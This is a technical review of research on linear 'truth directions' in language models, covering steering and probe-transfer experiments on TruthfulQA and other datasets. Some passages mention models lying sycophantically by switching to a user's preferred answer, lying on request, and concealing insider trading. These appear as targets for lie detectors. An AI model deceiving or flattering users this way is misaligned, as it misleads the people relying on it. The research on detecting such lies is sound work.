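Successful steering shows that a direction overlaps with something the model uses, but the two may still differ a good deal. For example, suppose two entries of a hidden state both vary with whether a statement is true, each with its own noise, and later layers use only the first. A probe will weight the two entries equally, because averaging them cancels some of the noise, so its direction is $(1, 1)$. Pushing the hidden state along that direction changes the answer because it changes the first entry. Erasing the second entry has no effect on the answer, even though a probe trained on that entry alone would work well.

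### What each intervention can show

Steering adds a direction to the hidden state to test whether that is enough to change the answer. A large addition can move the hidden state far from any that ordinary text produces, and the answer may change for unrelated reasons. Ablation removes the direction to test whether the answer depends on it, but this works only if the researcher removes it while the model is running. Cho and colleagues retested only a classifier after erasure, so their experiment provides no evidence about the model's answers.

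Patching replaces a hidden state with one from another input, so the new state is one the model really produces. Researchers can patch one position at a time to find where the relevant information is, as Kumaran and colleagues did with the line break after an answer. But the patched state also contains information about the other input's topic and wording. To attribute the effect to a direction, researchers have to swap only the part of the state along that direction, as in alignment search.

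The most common control is to steer with another vector of the same length. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows why researchers need this control. It steered models along directions that predict the final answer before the model has written any reasoning. Control vectors at right angles to these directions also changed a noticeable share of answers, though always fewer than the predictive directions did. The gap was wider in larger models, mainly because the control vectors affected them less.

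A random vector is a weak control in a large model because hidden states vary mostly along a few directions (fewer than 100 out of 8,192 in data from Ying and colleagues), and a random vector lies almost entirely outside them. Cho and colleagues also used an orthogonal control, made by taking a random vector and removing its component along the learned direction. In thousands of dimensions that component is tiny, so the two controls are nearly the same vector. A direction for another real property of text would be a stronger control.

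The output also has to stay fluent. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measure the disturbance on a set $N$ of neutral sentences as

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the next-token distributions without and with the intervention. $K$ is zero if the predictions don't change. Comparing directions at the same $K$ prevents one from winning just by disturbing the model more, although equal disturbance on neutral text doesn't guarantee equal disturbance on the task.

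### Flipping a true-or-false judgement

Marks and Tegmark ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They gave LLaMA-2 models two labelled examples followed by a new statement about the meaning of a Spanish word, which the models had to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added a truth direction to the hidden states of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They had found these directions using other material, such as the city statements.

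They scored each intervention by its normalised indirect effect. Let $D^+$ and $D^-$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ over true and false statements, and let $D^-_*$ be the average over false statements after the intervention. The effect is

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{D^-_* - D^-}{D^+ - D^-}.$$

If true statements average 0.6, false ones average −0.6, and the intervention raises the false ones to 0.3, the effect is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. Each cell lists the effect of shifting false statements toward "TRUE", followed by the effect of shifting true statements toward "FALSE".

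| Direction from | Method | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | Logistic regression | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| City statements | Difference of means | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| City statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| City statements and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.18, 0.46 |
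| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.27 |

Changing the models' activations along a direction computed from sentences about cities almost completely reversed their judgements about Spanish vocabulary. This is strong evidence that the models use something along that direction when they judge simple statements. The direction came from sentences with no question attached, whereas researchers trained the truth cones to produce "Yes". The direction is therefore less likely than the cones to represent agreement.

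The last row makes it less clear that the models are using truth. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction derived from likely and unlikely text with no factual claims had over half the effect of the best truth direction. Truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated in the Spanish statements, so this test can hardly separate them. Repeating it on negated translations, where the correlation reverses, would show which of the two the models use.

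### Which direction to push along

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means worked several times better than logistic regression, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Part of the gap probably comes from how Marks and Tegmark set the size of the push. They chose the length at which, according to the probe, the average false statement would become the average true one. For a probe with weights $w$ and a mean difference $\delta$, that push is

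$$\frac{w^\top\delta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w ,$$

which is the part of $\delta$ that lies along $w$. It can't be longer than $\delta$, and if the cosine between $w$ and $\delta$ is 0.3, it is only 30% as long. The comparison therefore mixes the choice of direction with the size of the push.

Sadeghi and Becker removed this problem by comparing directions at a fixed $K$. They used a family of directions that runs from a probe to the difference of means:

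$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class. Take the earlier example of a mean difference of $(2, 0)$ and a covariance matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. With $\lambda = 0$ the direction is proportional to $(2, -1)$, which separates the classes best. With $\lambda = 2$ it is proportional to $(4, -1)$, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches $(1, 0)$, the difference of means.

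One study tested truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For both concepts in all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched.

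The subtraction that helps a probe cancel noise explains this pattern. If the second number in the example reflects sentence length, pushing along $(2, -1)$ also lowers the length signal passed to later layers. That change uses up part of the allowed disturbance without affecting the truth signal.

### Steering written answers

A true-or-false judgement needs only a small change, because the model chooses between two words and the statement is already in the prompt. To answer an open question, the model has to pick the right name from thousands, and there is no answer yet for it to represent as true or false.

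Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make written answers more truthful. They worked on the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. Using 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, they trained a linear probe on every head in LLaMA 7B. Many heads were no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They kept the $K$ best heads and, at every token the model wrote, added

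$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

to each head's output, where $\theta$ is the truthful direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that head's outputs along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, by far the largest effect reported for written answers in this line of work. But a stronger push made answers less helpful, and TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful. Li and colleagues' main measure therefore multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't score well by declining every question.

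They also found that probe accuracy in LLaMA 7B was 40 points higher than the accuracy of the model's answers, and took this as a sign that the model has knowledge it doesn't express. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a probe that sorts supplied answers into true and false gets about half right by guessing, while a model that writes its own answers has no such baseline.

Cho and colleagues report a much smaller effect. They learned a correctness direction from 200 TruthfulQA questions and added it at every token while Qwen2-7B answered the other 617. The error rate was 0.56 without steering, 0.52 with the strongest steering towards correctness, and 0.61 with the strongest steering away from it. More than half of the 9-point swing came from making the model worse. The table gives the swing in percentage points for all six models they tested.

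| Model | Learned direction | Random | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

In Gemma-2-2B, both controls moved the error rate more than the learned direction did, but the opposite way. In Qwen2-7B, the 9.1-point swing was highly significant in a two-sample test. I estimate that the swings in the last three models would not be significant at the usual 5% level on the same test, though a question-by-question comparison might be more sensitive.

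The scoring is also weak. An answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the right reference answers than with the wrong ones. Cho and colleagues found this keyword judge too unreliable for measuring how well their probe detects errors in free-form answers. A steered model could score better by using phrases typical of TruthfulQA's right answers.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found no reliable benefit from steering. It compared seven ways to choose the direction, including the probe's weights, the difference of means and three trained adapters. None consistently changed success on held-out questions. One adapter, trained by reinforcement learning, raised its reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. With so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

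### Ranking and choosing supplied answers

Other tests avoid judging free text by measuring how the model ranks fixed answers. Lee and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B along the mean shift and measured the share of TruthfulQA questions on which it gave the best answer the highest probability. The share rose when they steered away from the hallucination side and fell when they steered towards it, with a total swing of 0.058. Steering along ten random directions kept the share between 0.321 and 0.342, while steering along the mean shift took it both above and below that range. Steering along the weights of a logistic regression probe gave 0.325 to 0.330, within the random range, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's result. Lee and colleagues call this a pilot because it covers one model and one dataset.

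Ying and colleagues compared general and specialised truth directions in Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,024 factual questions and paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Their measure was the change in

$$\log P(\text{right answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer}).$$

Directions specific to one domain raised the log of the ratio between the two probabilities by 0.05 on average (about a 5% increase in the ratio), while the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (about a 7% decrease). These results suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with variation related to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Both kinds of direction came from repeatedly fitted probes, so a general direction computed as a difference of means might steer better.

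The gain came from lowering the probability of the wrong answer, while the right answer's probability stayed about the same. The effect was largest where the model already strongly favoured the right answer and minimal where it favoured the wrong one, so steering rarely reversed a mistake. The wrong answers were also unrelated names taken from other questions, and making those less likely doesn't necessarily reduce the errors the model would make itself.

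A researcher can also use the direction to choose an answer without changing the model. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions and averaged the difference between the hidden state for the right answer and the mean hidden state for the wrong ones. They then scored each candidate answer to a new question by its position along this direction and chose the highest. Subtracting the wrong answers was essential, because a direction computed from the difference between a right answer and no answer mostly reflected the presence of any answer. On school science questions, that direction did worse than choosing the most probable option.

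Choosing answers with the better direction, rather than by probability, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 28.7% to 80.4% on TruthfulQA and from about 46% to 59% on the science questions. But scoring the hidden states doesn't change the network's computation, so these gains show that correctness can be read from those states, not that the model uses it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the signal exists internally but does not reach the output. Another possibility is that much of it appears only after the model has processed a complete answer, which is too late to affect how that answer begins.

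The method did not improve accuracy when the model wrote the candidate answers itself. Armstrong and colleagues had the model generate five answers to each trivia question, then used the direction learned from the science questions to pick one. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the difference between short supplied answers and longer generated ones. They propose learning the direction from answers in the same format as the generated ones, but haven't tested this.

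### Knowledge, caution or style

Steering with a fixed direction can make the model more likely to give a correct answer it already has available, make it decline more often, or change how it words its answers. It can't supply a missing fact, because the vector is the same for every question.

Sadeghi and Becker separated the first two effects on PopQA. For each question, they collected each model's default answer and five sampled ones. If the default was wrong but a sample was right, the model could produce the correct answer. If all six were wrong, they called the error uncertain when at most two samples repeated the default answer and confident when at least four did. They then steered the models towards "unknown", along the difference between questions with a right answer among the six and questions without one.

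Steering raised abstentions by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors but only 2 to 5 points on confident ones. It rarely corrected an error, even when the model could have given a right answer. So it mainly made the models more cautious, mostly where their answers already varied. The direction was meant to produce abstention, though, so a truth direction might still produce more right answers. Steering along a truth direction and sorting errors the same way would test this.

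Caution probably accounts for part of Li and colleagues' gain too, since the model also became less helpful. It explains less of Lee and colleagues' result, because the model had to rank the options and couldn't decline, although some of TruthfulQA's correct options are themselves refusals. Style is harder to rule out in either case, because both studies derived their directions from TruthfulQA's answers and tested them on the same benchmark. Li and colleagues' intervention also helped on three benchmarks with different kinds of question, but by less.

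## Does a direction learned on one kind of statement work on others?

A direction that represents truth in general should work on any subject and any form of statement, a standard Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity. Probes often don't meet this standard. A probe that is almost perfect on one dataset may do no better than chance on another, and researchers disagree about whether such failures mean models have no general truth direction.

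In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), Junteng Liu and colleagues argued that a general direction exists. (A hyperplane is the flat boundary that a linear probe draws between true and false.) According to Ying and colleagues, probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to new tasks. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Hadas Orgad and colleagues concluded instead that models encode several distinct notions of truth. They trained probes on a variety of question-answering datasets, and these generally failed on the other datasets. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the probes did transfer between similar tasks, such as two that both require recalling facts.

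These results are compatible, since a probe trained on one dataset can fail where a probe trained on 40 succeeds. The studies also differ in what they try to detect. Poulis and colleagues classify Orgad and colleagues' study as work on whether a model's own output is correct, not on whether statements are true.

### Seven sets of questions

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) also studied answers that models wrote themselves. Three chat models answered questions from seven datasets, and another language model marked the answers. Four datasets covered general knowledge (TriviaQA, NQ, SimpleQA and SQuAD), one biology (BioASQ) and two mathematics (SVAMP and GSM8K). The researchers trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset and tested it on the others.

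Probes transferred among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which all require recalling facts, but there was little transfer to or from biology or mathematics. This fits the earlier findings that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia direction failed on GSM8K and that CORAL's correction helped little on mathematics.

The cosine between the probes' weights was below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ. "Orthogonal" may be too strong for some of the pairs below 0.5, because random directions would have cosines much closer to zero. Pairs with more similar weights also transferred better, but the correlation was 0.59, so similarity accounted for only about a third of the variation in transfer.

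Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Most pairs of these probes had less than 15% of their entries in common, which they take as evidence that the tasks rely on different features. But many different sets of entries can carry the same signal, as Lee and colleagues found within single datasets, so we'd expect low overlap even if two tasks shared one signal.

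Probes trained on six of the datasets together did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself, and so did the best weighted sum of the six separate probes. But a single probe trained on all seven datasets came close to the task-specific probes, and adding up the separate probes' weights worked about as well. Azizian and colleagues argue that this sum works because the directions are nearly perpendicular and so don't interfere with one another. But identical directions wouldn't interfere either, so the result doesn't show that the directions are perpendicular.

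### Different falsehoods or different datasets

Lee and colleagues compared the mean shifts (the differences between class averages) for TruthfulQA, HaluEval's dialogues and FaithDial. The average absolute cosine between datasets was 0.12, so one dataset's class averages are only about 12% as far apart along another dataset's mean shift as along their own. The classes were typically 1.5 standard deviations apart along their own mean shift. If the spread is similar in both directions, a mean shift applied to another dataset should have an AUROC of about 0.55. Even after adaptation with 500 labelled examples from the new dataset, Mistral-7B's probes had an average AUROC of only 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

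These low cosines could mean that each dataset contains a different type of falsehood, or that each has its own quirks of format and style. Lee and colleagues tested this by splitting TruthfulQA into two halves with different categories of question. The halves' mean shifts had a cosine of 0.85, which the researchers take as evidence that types of falsehood matter more than quirks. But the test can't separate the two explanations, because both halves share TruthfulQA's format and writers. A direction that came from quirks of format and style would also be similar across the two halves and different in other datasets.

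Armstrong and colleagues computed correctness directions from ARC-Challenge (the school science questions), MMLU's biology questions and TruthfulQA. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, every pair of directions had an absolute cosine below 0.15, although estimating each direction from only 50 examples probably pushed these values towards zero. The ARC direction didn't transfer to TruthfulQA, which the researchers attribute to the low cosine. But a low cosine doesn't reliably predict failure to transfer. The ARC and MMLU biology directions also had a cosine below 0.15, yet the ARC direction transferred to related MMLU subjects, where it was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing the most probable answer.

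### Training on several datasets

Cho and colleagues got better results from joint training. They trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. They then trained on three of the four datasets at a time and tested on the fourth. The table gives average AUROCs over the three test datasets. The last column, for probes trained on the test dataset itself, comes from a separate experiment that used eight PLS directions instead of five.

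| Model | TruthfulQA only | Three other datasets | Test dataset itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Joint training raised the five instruction-tuned models' scores from 0.39–0.66 to 0.73–0.91. The 0.39 is Mistral-7B's and is uncertain, because that model's transfer scores had a standard deviation of about 0.20 between runs. Qwen2-7B's joint probe nearly matched probes trained on the test datasets. The GPT-2 models gained almost nothing. They are the only models tested with fewer than a billion parameters and also the only ones without instruction tuning, so the experiment can't show which difference is responsible.

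Probes trained only on TruthfulQA fail on other datasets partly because they overfit. On Qwen2-7B, a probe trained on the full hidden state scored 0.50 on SciQ, 0.47 on CommonsenseQA and 0.69 on FEVER. Restricting the probe to five PLS directions raised these scores to 0.64, 0.61 and 0.79. The full probe had presumably used details of TruthfulQA that don't appear in the other datasets.

Azizian and colleagues used the full hidden state, which may be one reason joint training didn't help them. Their tasks also varied more than Cho and colleagues' did, ranging from trivia to math word problems, and their models wrote their own answers. Cho and colleagues used four datasets that all pair short questions or claims with supplied answers.

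Cho and colleagues left HaluEval out of these averages. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, although probes trained on HaluEval itself scored at least 0.98. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.08 in absolute value, which would suggest that they are unrelated, but in that case the transferred probes should have scored about 0.5.

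### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides of the dispute can be right, because a model may have some truth directions that work on every kind of statement, some that work on only one, and some that work on several. To test this, they assembled statements that express five kinds of truth and added two datasets in which lying doesn't simply mean stating something false.

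| Dataset | True or honest | False or dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Calling a wrong action wrong | Calling a wrong action "not wrong" |
| Sycophantic lying | Repeating its original answer, which the user also prefers | Switching to a different answer because the user prefers it |
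| Expectation-inverted lying | A false statement, after a request to play a dishonest person | A true statement, after the same request |

The sycophantic examples come from science and mathematics questions in MMLU. The model answered each question first without any context, then again after a message in which a user, presented as an expert, favoured one of the options. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the main model in the study, switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time.

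Probes scored above 0.95 within each dataset. A probe trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. For example, one trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. Restricting the sycophantic examples to questions that the model had originally answered correctly made little difference. Post-training seems to widen this gap for sycophancy.

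The labels in the expectation-inverted dataset reverse literal truth, so a probe that detected literal truth should score near 0 on it. A probe that detected whether the model was defying the request should score near 1. The observed score of 0.55 fits neither prediction. The request to play a dishonest person may weaken the signal that the probes learned, or the probes may respond to a mixture of literal truth and compliance. A probe trained on the inverted dataset scored about 0.28 on the other statements, so it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

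Wording may explain some of the transfer among the five kinds of truth. Ying and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write true claims of the first four kinds and then make each one false, sometimes by adding "not" or "no". They don't report how often, but negation must be more common in the false claims than in the true ones. Their probes could detect this difference because they use the average hidden state over every token, including "not". Negation can't explain all the transfer, because the ethical examples come from an existing dataset and follow a different format. Repeating the test with equal numbers of true and false negated claims would show how much of the transfer remains.

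When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets together, it worked on all of them, including both kinds of lie, and did about as well as the best individual probes.

### A similarity measure that predicts transfer

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their weights with a modified cosine:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}} .$$

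Here $w_A$ is the transferred probe, $w_B$ is the probe trained on the test dataset, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The modified cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data, because its numerator is the scores' covariance and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

Suppose hidden states have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 9 and 1. Two probes with weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Their modified cosine is $(9-1)/(9+1) = 0.8$, because most of the variation in both scores comes from the entry the probes weight equally. In real hidden states, thousands of entries vary so little that their weights hardly affect the scores, but the ordinary cosine counts those weights as much as any others.

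Across pairs of datasets, the modified cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the modified cosine always explained more than 95%, while the ordinary cosine sometimes explained only 1%. The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs of real datasets, even pairs with nearly perfect transfer.

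An $R^2$ of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks, because the probe trained on the test dataset is already almost perfect there, so any probe whose scores closely match its scores must also separate true from false. The measure also requires labelled examples of the new kind of statement, so researchers can't use it to predict in advance that a probe will fail. It is mainly useful for showing that low ordinary cosines between probes are weak evidence for separate truth directions. It may also explain Cho and colleagues' result on HaluEval, because two probes with nearly perpendicular weights can still give strongly opposed scores.

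### Removing what the datasets share

Ying and colleagues then used erasure to separate general directions from specific ones. The procedure works as follows:

1. Train a probe on all the datasets, remove its direction from the hidden states, and repeat until there are five perpendicular general directions.
2. Do the same with smaller groups of datasets, to remove the directions that only some of them share.
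3. Train probes on each dataset separately, using what is left.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test about concealing insider trading. The probes from the last step still did well on their own dataset, but most were close to chance on the others. This poor transfer is largely a result of the method, because the earlier steps had removed whatever the datasets share. The probes' success on their own data is more informative, because it shows that each dataset contains a signal of its own, which could be a specific kind of truth or a quirk of the dataset. Repeated removal can also overcount directions, so the five general ones may not be five separate signals.

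In another test, the researchers used LEACE, a method that changes hidden states as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe can predict a chosen label. After erasing one kind of truth, they trained new probes on the others. Each probe still classified its own kind perfectly, so none needed the erased directions. But each now transferred to some kinds and failed on others, and the pattern depended on which kind had been erased. This is the best evidence for directions shared by several kinds of truth but not all. When the researchers fitted a simple model of shared directions to all these scores, it gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six datasets.

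### Harder statements

The five kinds of truth are all fairly easy to judge. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and made the task harder. They began with single facts ("The city of Paris is in France"), negated facts and pairs of facts joined by "and", then used counting statements about lists of two to six cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". A separate series contained equations with one to three arithmetic operations.

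In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on single facts transferred well to negated and paired facts at layer 25. They also worked on two-city lists but did much worse on longer ones. The two-city statements don't require counting, because the model only has to determine whether both cities are in the named country. A probe trained on two-city statements was almost perfect on new ones but scored only 0.57 on five-city statements. A probe trained on five-city statements scored 0.82, so the hidden states contain relevant information that the transferred probe missed. New probes trained on three-city lists did much worse than those trained on two-city lists, and longer lists lowered the scores only a little further.

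Arithmetic followed a similar pattern. Probes trained on equations with one operation did much worse on equations with two, and worse still on equations with three. Probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. Yet a probe trained on one-operation equations averaged 0.96 on the factual statements. Equations and sentences about cities have little in common, so this is good evidence for a shared signal, at least for statements the model can judge easily.

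Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the model could answer the harder questions. If it can't count the German cities in a list, its hidden states may not clearly encode whether a statement about the count is true, and the failure wouldn't show that it represents counting and geography differently. The 0.82 doesn't rule this out, because a rough estimate would be enough to reject many false counts. The harder statements were also longer, which the researchers acknowledge as another possible cause.

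### Asking the model to judge

In most of these experiments, the model processes a statement on its own. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and took the hidden state at the colon. For single, negated and paired facts, the directions learned with the question were almost perpendicular to those learned without it. Directions learned with differently worded questions were very similar to one another.

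Adding the question also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. Probes trained on one-operation equations averaged 1.0 on the factual statements. Probes trained on two-operation equations, which had transferred poorly without the question, averaged 0.96. Transfer to counting over longer lists stayed low with every version of the prompt.

In control experiments, replacing the colon with a full stop hardly changed the directions, while dropping "Answer" brought them back close to those learned without a question. Keeping "Answer:" but replacing the question with "Read the following sentence" or with unrelated words changed the directions less than the question did, and transfer was much the same as without any instruction. The effect therefore seems to depend on both a request for a judgement and a place to give it. The model is about to reply at that point, so the probe may be detecting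 the upcoming reply. Such a probe could work on many subjects because the possible replies are always the same, even if the model has no common representation of truth before it is asked.

### From statements to questions

Bao and colleagues report some of the best transfer from simple statements, though they count any AUROC above 0.5 (chance) as success, which is a very lenient standard. They first trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They then trained probes on affirmative and negated statements together and tested them in Llama-3.1-8B on statements joined by "and" or "or". Every probe beat chance, and on three topics the results were better for "and" than for "or".

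Their tests on question answering are more convincing. Probes trained on simple statements generally did better at separating right from wrong MMLU answers than probes trained on MMLU itself. One likely reason is that the model doesn't know the answers to many MMLU questions, so training on them adds noise. Putting five worked examples before the question usually helped the probes, and it helped almost as much when three of the five were wrong. The probes also transferred to questions about a supplied passage and to judging whether a summary was faithful to an article.

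Llama-3.1-8B wrote 20 answers to each TriviaQA question, and 55.3% of the answers were right. A probe classified 80.3% of the answers as true, and 64.1% of those were right. The probe therefore kept about 93% of the right answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones. Its success on the model's own answers is consistent with Azizian and colleagues' findings, since both the training statements and the trivia questions depend on recalling facts.

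### One concept or several

A probe trained on one kind of statement learns the direction that best separates true from false statements of that kind, even if another direction would work on more kinds. It can therefore fail on other kinds even when a general direction exists, as happened with negation. Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, with the following averages.

| | True | False |
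|---|---|---|
| Kind A | $(1, 1)$ | $(-1, -1)$ |
| Kind B | $(1, -1)$ | $(-1, 1)$ |

Suppose also that the two numbers vary independently within each class, each with a variance of 1. A probe trained on kind A points along $(1, 1)$. Its AUROC is 0.98 on kind A but 0.5 on kind B, where both classes get an average score of 0. A probe trained on both kinds points along $(1, 0)$ and has an AUROC of 0.92 on each.

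We can describe the same hidden states in two ways. In the first, the first number represents truth in general, and the second represents something that tends to be higher for true statements of kind A and for false statements of kind B. In the second, we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the averages for true and false statements differ only along one axis for kind A and only along the other for kind B. The model then appears to have two unrelated signals, and the joint probe points halfway between them. Both descriptions predict the same probe scores, so neither a successful joint probe nor failed transfer shows whether the model has one concept of truth or several.

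Testing a joint probe on a kind of statement left out of its training is more revealing, because a probe that only combines separate signals should fail there. Ying and colleagues' joint probe was trained on examples from every dataset, so its success could come from combining separate signals. Liu and colleagues' probes transferred to new tasks, as did Cho and colleagues' joint probes for the larger models, but Azizian and colleagues' probes mostly didn't. These results suggest that tasks based on recalling facts share a signal, but the evidence that it extends to mathematics, counting or sycophancy is much weaker.

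Interventions could show whether the model uses a shared direction. Ying and colleagues found that their general direction steered the model less well than the specific ones. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that only the specific ones affect the output. But every question in their test asked for a fact, which favours directions learned from factual statements.

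A detector that combines separate signals would work as well as one based on a single concept, provided its training data included every kind of falsehood it will be used to detect. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most varied data possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still go undetected. A detector trained only on their five kinds of truth would miss most sycophantic lies, even though the same hidden states contain enough information to detect them.

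## Why does this structure arise, and do different models share it?

Base language models are trained only to predict the next token, not to label sentences as true or false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that a truth direction might still develop because keeping track of truth makes some tokens easier to predict. They worked out this explanation in a network small enough to analyse completely, then looked for signs of it in pretrained models.

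### Why truth helps prediction

Ravfogel and colleagues assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most pages to also say that the earth is flat. If a model encodes that the first claim is false, it can give the second a higher probability.

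One experiment measured the benefit using generated four-token sequences of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. If the attributes are capitals, for example, a sequence could be "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". Each subject has one right attribute. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in a sequence are right, and otherwise both are random.

Suppose that 80% of sequences are true and there are 512 possible attributes. A network that knows the facts but ignores whether the first pair was true should give the right second attribute a probability of about 0.80 and divide the rest evenly. Its average loss on that token is 1.74. A network that checks the first pair can be nearly certain after a true one and spread its probability evenly after a false one, which lowers the average loss to 1.25. With very many attributes, the saving approaches

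$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho).$$

It peaks at 0.69 when half the sequences are true and shrinks to 0.06 when 99% are.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weak. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were labelled certainly false, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance predicts. But these labels mark events that the article presents as not having happened, so an article that accurately denies several rumours would count as a cluster of falsehoods.

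### How a small network detects a mismatch

The network has one attention layer, a normalisation step and no MLP. In the version that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed mathematically, attention simply averages over the tokens so far, so the hidden state at the first attribute $y$ mixes contributions from $y$ and from the subject $x$. Let $g(x)$ be the right attribute for $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ the subject to which $y$ belongs. After training, the two tokens together contribute

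$$\big(c_1\,e_{g^{-1}(y)}-c_2\,e_x\big)+\big(c_3\,u_{g(x)}-c_4\,u_y\big),$$

where the $e$ and $u$ vectors are perpendicular markers for input and output tokens, and the coefficients are positive. If the attribute is right, then $g^{-1}(y)=x$ and $g(x)=y$, so the two terms in each bracket wholly or partly cancel. If it is wrong, all four remain, and the hidden state is longer.

The normalisation converts this difference in length into a direction. Suppose each term has length 1, and the hidden state also contains one marker for the attribute itself and one for its position. Only these two markers remain after a true pair, so the length is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, while six terms remain after a false pair, so the length is $\sqrt6\approx2.45$. Dividing by the length scales the position marker to 0.71 after every true pair and 0.41 after every false one. A probe that uses only the position marker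 can now separate true pairs from false ones.

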